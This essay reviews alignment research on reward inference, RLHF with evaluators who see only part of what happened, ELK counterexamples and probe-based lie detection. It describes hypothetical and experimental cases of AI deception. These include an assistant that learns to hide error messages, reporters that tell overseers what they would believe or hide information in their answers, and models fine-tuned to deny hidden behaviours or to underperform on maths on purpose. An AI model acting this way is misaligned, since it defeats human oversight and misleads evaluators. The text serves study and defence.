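Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer a reward function with the right best policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For the observer to rank all the other policies correctly too, the person must be Boltzmann-rational, though β may differ from the assumed value. Assuming that the person is optimal provides no such guarantee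 for any kind of error.

None of the three standard planners is robust to a wrong discount rate. In the original town, a potential of 4 for the bakery gives rewards of 2 and 0 for the left and right roads from home, and −1 and −3 for the left and right roads from the bakery. These rewards fit the driver's behaviour if an observer assumes she is optimal with a γ of 0.5, because going to the bakery and staying there is worth 2 − 1 = 1, while staying at home is worth 0. If her γ is really 0.9, going to the bakery and staying there is worth 2 − 9 = −7. An assistant that used these rewards with her real γ would therefore keep her at home, although she wants to be at the bakery.

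That result concerns exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of errors with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies identically and 1 when one is the negative of the other. They concluded that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the reward function.

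This is again a worst-case claim, because the paper's definition of robustness requires the error to be small for every reward function the person might have. Knowing something about the reward function can help. For example, if only one event carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm because it does not affect which policies are best.

### An attempt to learn human biases

If assuming the wrong planner is risky, an alternative is to learn the planner from data. This is impossible without any assumptions, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well it could be done with a few. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

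Their demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal and five had biases, such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The researchers used a neural network with a built-in planning procedure as the planner and trained it on 8,000 demonstrations.

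One method trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, so that it learned how the demonstrator planned. The researchers then searched for the rewards that best explained the other 1,000 demonstrations. The second method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted this learned planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the greatest possible true reward this earned. The averages over all twelve demonstrators were as follows.

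| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, without that start | 2.6% |

Assuming that people are close to optimal therefore turned an almost useless reward function into a fairly good one. Knowing the rewards for 7,000 tasks was only about three points better. However, the assumption was roughly true of these demonstrators, which the researchers had designed, and it might fit real people less well.

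The version without the optimal start also shows the ambiguity in practice. After the walls in the grids were changed, this version correctly predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet it had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted, so judging the methods by their predictions of behaviour would have favoured the wrong one.

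Shah and colleagues were cautious about their successes because the neural network was an imperfect planner. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning procedure earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the two learning methods earned 86.9 and 88.5 per cent. (The paper's text gives 86.2 instead of 88.5, but its table lists 86.2 under a variant of the method.) They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators. The exact procedure assumed an optimal demonstrator, and it earned only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9 per cent, well below both learning methods.

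### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, the data are people's comparisons of a system's behaviour. If people see all of that behaviour and choose in a Boltzmann-rational way, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the case where people see only part of the behaviour.

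In their model, an evaluator sees observations such as a log file and forms a belief about what really happened. She then compares the total rewards that she expects given that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her. The researchers define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

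- Deceptive inflation: the system makes her overestimate its performance more, and so looks better to her.
- Overjustification: the system makes her underestimate its performance less, but at a cost that leaves it performing worse.

They proved that at least one of these failures must occur if the observations contain no randomness, RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to her. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and looks worth 9, while the trained one is worth 7 and looks worth 12. The gap between apparent and true value is −1 for the best policy and 5 for the trained one. This gap equals a policy's average overestimate minus its average underestimate, so a larger gap means that overestimates have grown, underestimates have shrunk, or both.

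In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. An empty log could mean that the assistant never tried to install the program, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the empty log to an error message, so the assistant learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious of an empty log, the assistant learns to print long logs that she would rather not read.

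These failures occur because standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the evaluator, but some ambiguity can remain even with the right model. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and her choices show that she values this log at 5. Successes with and without suppression could be worth 5 each, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. Her choices reveal only the average, just as the instrument in the first section revealed only a sum. If the learning system settles on 10 for suppression, the assistant will have a reason to hide errors even though the model of her beliefs is correct.

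Unlike shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, but it does not always arise. In the example with the long logs, her choices alone leave one combination of values undetermined. A reward function that adds up step by step cannot vary in that way, so the total rewards are identifiable up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues tested both forms of RLHF on simulated evaluators, with two levels of trust in each example. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases. The version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Their theory had predicted ambiguity in the case where this version failed. It had also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

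Using this method with real people would require knowing what each evaluator believes when she sees each observation. The researchers proved that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. But beliefs vary between people, and in complicated settings people don't form beliefs about every detail of what happened. The researchers suggest letting evaluators question the AI about what it did, which would help only if it answered truthfully.

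### Recovering the rewards of language models

Recent work applies inverse reinforcement learning to AI systems themselves. RLHF gives a language model tendencies that resemble the pursuit of some reward, but this reward is hard to inspect, as *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out. If researchers could reconstruct it from the model's outputs, they could check whether training had produced the intended objective. A language model is easier to study than a person in one respect, since researchers can give it as many prompts as they like, but they still have to assume a planner to infer its reward.

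*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. It assumes that preferences between paired outputs follow the same noisy formula that RLHF uses for human comparisons, and it uses the spread of the distribution to measure non-identifiability. It then checks whether the uncertainty estimates are trustworthy and whether the inferred reward is useful for training. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by building failures into the learning objective instead of treating all preference pairs alike, and claims provable gains in identifiability. Such gains can narrow the set of possible rewards but still leave more than one.

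These papers take non-identifiability from the theory and try to measure or reduce it, which is different from observing it in a language model. A wide distribution over rewards could also result from too little data. To tell which is the cause, one could keep adding data and check whether the spread stops shrinking. Even a narrow distribution would depend on the assumed planner. Finding two reward functions that fit a model's choices equally well but favour different outputs on new prompts would be more direct evidence. The 2019 grid experiments came close, because the researchers knew the true rewards and could see that the inferred reward function was bad even though the predictions were good.

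*IR$^3$* (2026) audits a language model trained with RLHF by reconstructing the objective the model learned and searching the reconstruction for features associated with reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. The aim is to repair those features. If several reconstructions fit the model's behaviour equally well, a suspicious feature might appear in one but not another, so finding it in one would not establish that the model's own objective contains it.

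## Counterexamples to proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an AI system that tells people the truth and one that tells them what they would believe anyway give the same answers to every question that people get right. Watching a driver leaves a similar ambiguity, because someone who loves a bakery takes the same roads as someone who loathes it but always chooses badly. Developers, however, can look inside an AI system as well as at its answers, so they have more evidence than someone watching a driver.

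### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating the many devices in a vault. It chooses its plans using a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage.

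Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond from behind a screen that shows the camera a picture of it. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so its internal state contains information about the tampering that the footage doesn't reveal. The developers add a reporter, a component that reads this internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter truthfully answered no, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

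One proposal is to train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, for example because a weak AI was running the vault and any tampering was obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer truthfully when people cannot tell what happened. Whether it does depends on which of two kinds of reporter the training produces.

Christiano and colleagues describe these reporters precisely by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and it can be used to calculate the probability of some variables given the values of others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the people's net has a single variable for the diamond's location. A direct translator searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and reports where it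 is. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude.

### Why the labels do not separate the two reporters

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked screen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
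| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training loss measures how far a reporter's answers are from the human labels. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, all correctly labeled and none involving a perfect screen. Both reporters match every label, so both have a loss of zero, and another million cases of this kind would not change that. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip, because the training does not favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true.

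As long as the predictor is right about the diamond, the two reporters disagree only in cases where people are wrong. Including such cases in the training data makes the problem worse, because their labels are wrong. If 20 of the 10,000 cases involve a perfect screen, the human simulator still matches every label, while the direct translator gets a worse loss because it correctly reports the 20 thefts.

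Christiano and colleagues consider wrong labels the more manageable problem. Another AI could point out ways a label might be mistaken, and the developers could drop any case that people were no longer sure about. If 10,000 cases were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no wrong labels, but the two reporters would still perform equally well in training.

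Developers can try to break the tie with regularisation, which penalises some feature of the reporter itself, such as its size. If two reporters have the same loss, training then favours the one with the smaller penalty. It is difficult to find a penalty that always favours the direct translator.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test proposals on paper, in a game between two researchers. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works and how people reason, and the builder says what an honest reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may object that this world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

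The breaker wins only if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better, so a borderline case is not enough. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but they list signs of knowledge. One is that part of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact and thereby improves the model's predictions. The vault's predictor shows this sign, because it would predict the footage badly without accounting for the screen.

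The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that secretly builds tiny machines to replace everything in the room with fakes, which respond convincingly to almost any experiment. The builder, the person proposing the method, can't dismiss this scenario as far-fetched and has to show that it is impossible.

### More varied training cases

One way to get better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool observers, then use the operator's labels instead of theirs. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, but the direct translator gets it right.

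The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's labels, but it will miss an attack that exploits some fact about transistors that nobody knows. The builder can then propose AI assistants that do research and teach people such facts. But training those assistants might cost far more than training the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only a little to the predictor's training cost. In their example, a model that can explain to people why a particular protein folds as it does could well be much more expensive to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold.

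Extra sensors do not solve the problem either. Even if people label the cases using cameras whose footage the predictor has never had to predict, a human simulator can estimate what those cameras would show and report what a person would infer from all the cameras.

All these replies assume the predictor has relevant knowledge that people could not learn within the budget, even with help. If people could learn all of it, they could construct and correctly label cases that the human simulator would get wrong.

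### Penalties on complexity

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a direct translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. The translator may therefore be simpler, and if it is, a complexity penalty would favour it.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the human simulator needs 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the direct translator needs one for every 100 in the predictor. If the predictor has 100 million parameters, the translator needs 1 million and has the smaller penalty. If the predictor has 10 billion, the translator needs 100 million and the simulator has the smaller penalty. On these assumptions, the strategy works for small predictors and fails for large ones, so tests on small predictors would be misleading.

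This counterexample assumes that translation gets more complex without limit as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents a room as physical fields. To count the people in the room, a translator would have to identify atoms from the fields, then molecules, then solid bodies. They admit that this example is not very realistic and that the complexity could not keep growing forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing neural networks.

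### Penalties on computation time

A human simulator has to reason through the whole human model even to answer a single question. A direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, so a penalty on computation time might favour the direct translator even when the predictor is very large.

The counterexample assumes that the human model can answer every training question with fairly little computation. The simulator's running time then stays constant, while the direct translator may have to read a large share of the predictor's variables. With 10 trillion variables, even a trivial operation on each takes a lot of computation. The builder could look for questions that require harder reasoning, but a question about the contents of an encrypted message, for example, would not favor the translator, because the predictor cannot decrypt the message either. Christiano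 and colleagues could not rule out a well-chosen set of questions that the translator answers much faster, and said that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

In a variation on this strategy, the penalty also counts the computation that the predictor does before the reporter can answer. The predictor works out the footage last, so a human simulator, which needs the footage, should have to wait longer than a direct translator. The breaker describes a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore answer earlier than an honest one if it says "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is. This counterexample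 assumes that people's future beliefs are sometimes settled before the facts are.

### Consistency checks

People can also compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose the thief's screen slips in one of two almost identical plans. A human simulator will report tampering only in that case, which looks suspicious because the plans barely differ. Training could penalise such patterns, even though each answer looks reasonable by itself.

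Training against these checks could instead produce a reporter whose false answers fit together. The breaker has to assume both that some false story passes every check and that constructing it takes less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, and people normally need some preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories. They think constructing the story could take less computation because the checks depend mostly on the human model, which does not grow with the predictor. They described this argument as "very far from watertight", and it is weaker than the one about complexity because nobody has described how to construct the false story with so little computation.

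### Rewarding variable answers

The Alignment Research Center invited outside proposals in early 2022. Several entrants noticed that a human simulator always gives the same answer to identical footage, while a direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a perfect fake. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example by basing the reward on how hard the answers are to predict.

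The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed. Suppose people who see a certain kind of footage are 90 per cent sure that the diamond is safe, and the diamond has been stolen in 10 out of 100 such cases. The reporter uses the seed to choose 10 of the 100 cases at random and says "stolen" in those. Its answers vary exactly as much as an honest reporter's, but on average it identifies only one of the 10 thefts. If the developers train only on cases that people are sure about, these errors do not affect the training loss.

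Here the breaker again assumes that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, so adding a random choice to the simulator requires relatively little extra complexity and computation. The centre had already listed this assumption, so the best proposals of this kind received only an honourable mention.

A related idea, which did better, rewards the reporter when a second AI with limited computing power can use its answers, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little with this, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Even if the developers allow only fixed answers and check them for consistency, the reporter could hide information in its answers about details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. For this counterexample to work, the breaker has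 to assume that the reporter can hide the information efficiently. The centre considered that a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

The centre received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to it and promising enough, or that took a new idea to break. Most entries used approaches the centre had already considered, and it was surprised by how similar they were. This is some evidence that no easy solution had been overlooked, but the entrants had all started from the same report, which may have led them towards the same ideas.

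### What the counterexamples establish

Each counterexample rules out a guarantee for only one strategy, and it does not always show that the strategy would fail in the breaker's own world. For example, where the two reporters are exactly tied, Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which one training would find. The post on held-out sensors and undetectable machines says "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible" and does not try to estimate their probability.

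Many of the counterexamples work only if simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state, which depends on the predictor. Researchers can in principle measure this, and experiments on trained reporters have begun to provide evidence. Even where simulation is faster, an honest reporter might still be practical to run. If direct translation always took 0.1 per cent of the predictor's computation, it would eventually take more computation than simulating a person as predictors grew, but it would never add more than 0.1 per cent to the total. The obstacle would then be getting training to select the honest reporter.

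The breaker's assumptions also have to be compatible with one another, because a strategy that fails in one world might be combined with another that works there. The Alignment Research Center therefore listed the assumptions together and asked entrants either to handle a world with all of these features or to show that some of them conflict. One counterexample needs a predictor with a short description. It responds to the proposal to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, as a human simulator does because it needs only the footage. A simulator could avoid that penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other, which adds little complexity if the description is short. The complexity counterexample, meanwhile, needs a predictor with a vast number of variables. These two assumptions are compatible, though they may seem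 to conflict, because a few simple physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms would satisfy both.

Christiano and colleagues first thought that the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator. After several partial successes, they wrote that it was no longer clear whether there was a fundamental difficulty, and that if there was, nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured it. Christiano put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent. The counterexamples are therefore fairly weak evidence of a fundamental limit, although they are good evidence that the particular strategies need something more.

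### The worst-case standard and its critics

Christiano and colleagues judge strategies by their worst case partly because they fear that methods will break down as AI improves, but they also give practical reasons. Researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and they can study problems that current models are too weak to exhibit. Real predictors will be messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues expect them to do some similar reasoning and see no reason why messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train. A strategy that fails for a Bayes net would therefore be suspect for a real predictor.

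A strategy that worked for Bayes nets could still fail for a predictor that had learned to pursue goals of its own. Most of the report by Christiano and colleagues is about the mismatch between human and machine concepts, but they were unsure whether this mismatch made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

*elk shaving*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls the report "an incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space". It suggests that the worst-case game is attractive because it lets people "make progress" and have intricate discussions. It also asks how trusting the reporter's answers differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone. One difference is that the developers choose how to train the reporter and can penalise features of its internal structure. If they found a training method that worked, which nobody had done, they would have a reason to trust the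 reporter that did not depend on the AI's good intentions.

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback. The authors shared much of this concern but argued that precise counterexamples are a form of feedback. Counterexamples do help in rejecting strategies, but they provide no feedback about which failures are likely. The authors also described an optimistic view on which a reporter trained only on easy questions will answer the hard ones truthfully, so the problem never arises in practice. None of the counterexamples refutes that view, because it is a prediction about actual systems. An experimenter who disagrees with the worst-case standard can still use a counterexample to decide what to measure, such as whether the reporter becomes less truthful as the predictor grows.

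### From reporters to explanations

By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center had changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond, instead of training a reporter to say whether the diamond is there. Normally, the explanation is that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the footage looks the same but that explanation no longer applies. A system that had found the normal explanation could flag the case as anomalous even if nobody understood what had happened.

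In the post, the centre also suggests simple test cases, such as a grid in which a robot and a thief push around a diamond that sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. The centre expects ordinary training to produce an honest reporter here, because it sees very little reason to think that a human simulator would be easier to learn. So it does not expect its counterexamples to apply to every system in which people see only part of what happens.

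The new approach needs a definition of "explanation" that is weaker than proof, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's parameters that diamonds tend to stay where they are. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Mark Xu co-wrote and discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), is about how to make this kind of heuristic reasoning mathematical. It is not an attempt to prove that ELK is impossible. According to the 2022 post, however, there was a good chance that finding the explanations would not be possible "via this plan or any other". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors that looked for unusual internal activity discriminated well on only some tasks.

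Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the later work a more measurable goal, which is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on many sample inputs would. The work still targets the worst case. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had come back as the centre's executive director, described the plan as a bet on two claims. He thought it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gave less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way.

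He also guessed that there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control would fail before AI became broadly superhuman, which is the kind of breakdown the worst-case standard is meant to guard against. He gave the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

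## Tests on trained models of whether reporters learn to imitate human judgement

A direct translator and a human simulator disagree only where people are wrong, and in real use nobody knows which cases those are. Experimenters therefore ask questions they can answer themselves and add a second source of answers that is sometimes wrong in a known way. They train a reporter only on cases where that source is right, then test it on cases where that source is wrong. The reporter behaves like a direct translator if it still gives the true answers, and like a human simulator if it gives the second source's answers, although that source is rarely an actual person's judgement.

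In most of these tests the reporter is a linear probe. A language model produces thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, and the probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that rates every false statement above every true one scores 0.

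*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) used an early form of this design. Simple techniques beat the baselines on its datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

### Models that make mistakes on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 41 + 22 = 73 true and 41 + 22 = 63 false.

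A probe trained on Alice's prompts can succeed by finding either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because these are the same for Alice, but they differ for Bob. The researchers trained each probe on up to 4,000 of Alice's examples and measured how much of the gap it closed between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned the truth. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then closed 75 per cent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 in a range from 0.53 to 0.87.

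So the bad reporter is not inevitable, but it did appear in later layers, where probes sometimes copied the model's output. Mallen and colleagues avoided this by using the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. A developer could apply that rule without knowing anything about Bob, but the researchers chose it partly because they had seen probes on middle layers transfer better.

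*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a much more extreme version of the same failure. At the final layer, probes fitted only on cases where the model complied scored near zero when the model answered falsely. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that had learned to answer falsely because falsehoods were rewarded. The near-zero score means that the first probes reliably tracked the model's output, and so got the truth backwards when the model answered falsely. The final layer also encoded the truth, but truth and output matched in the compliant cases, so fitting on those cases did not favour the truth. Adding labelled lies fixed the problem, but this helps only if developers can recognise enough lies to label.

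*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar with different kinds of falsehood when it tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Sycophantic lies are probably the closest thing in these datasets to a human simulator's answers. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general signal for truth existed, but narrower training failed to select it. Probes also transferred better between ordinary truths and sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, which suggests that chatbot training makes models represent the two less similarly.

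### Probes trained without labels

If human labels are sometimes wrong, one response is to stop using them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

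(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared sum penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The other term stops the probe from answering one half to everything.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets. Most datasets had 1,000 questions, with 60 per cent used for training and 40 per cent for testing. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy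 of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This result matters most for eliciting latent knowledge, but it rests largely on one model because most of the others were not misled.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would have the right kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has this consistency. For any such feature, such as whether the question contains the word "banana", a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Then p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 = 0 and min(p⁺, p⁻) = 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible.

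They also proved that for any imperfect probe, other probes with the same loss can give any pattern of answers. Replacing each of a question's two probabilities, p, with 1 − p flips the answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum is still 0.1 away from 1. (The min term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, so the proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.) Truth is therefore not identifiable from this objective, however many unlabelled questions are added.

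Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems do not establish which probe training will find, or whether a linear probe can represent every feature, and they address these gaps with experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent. Many of the 50 CCS runs instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

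When the prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, the unsupervised probes reported her opinion. This could mean the probes were acting as human simulators, but the researchers note that they may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a subtler test, the prompt gave no opinion to copy and only showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her answer for texts about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic. A probe trained with correct labels did well in all the experiments, so the failures came from training without labels.

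Correct labels on easy questions are not always enough either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1, alongside a probe trained on labelled comparisons of two numbers. Each prompt gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt also mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

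The same paper tested whether the methods could tell if real political statements from a fact-checking website were correct. Every method except one group of combined probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. That includes the probe trained on easy labels, which is roughly the strategy of training a reporter where people are sure and hoping that it generalises. Mixing easy labels with unsupervised training sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues point out that these failures would go unnoticed in the applications that matter, because nobody would have the correct answers to check against.

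### Lies that researchers train into a model

Probes have looked much better at catching lies that the prompt asks a model to tell. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a lie. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 per cent.

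They then asked whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on trained ones. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model could answer correctly when not asked to lie. For trained lies, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen, an open Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One type of model treats the user as a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

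The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
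| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Accuracy fell almost to chance for two of the detectors, but AUROC fell less. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 still tends to rank lies above honest answers. The researchers had set the thresholds to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, and those thresholds evidently suited the new models badly. So part of the failure looks like poor calibration, and part is a real loss of signal.

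Training explains at most part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt, the first and third detectors in the table were still near chance, so they apparently fail on this kind of secret however the model acquires it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

Another detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the models' written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only answers in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

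### Does the model believe what the researchers planted?

A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex without believing it. The model isn't lying in either case, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained for testing lie detectors, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors are therefore hard to interpret.

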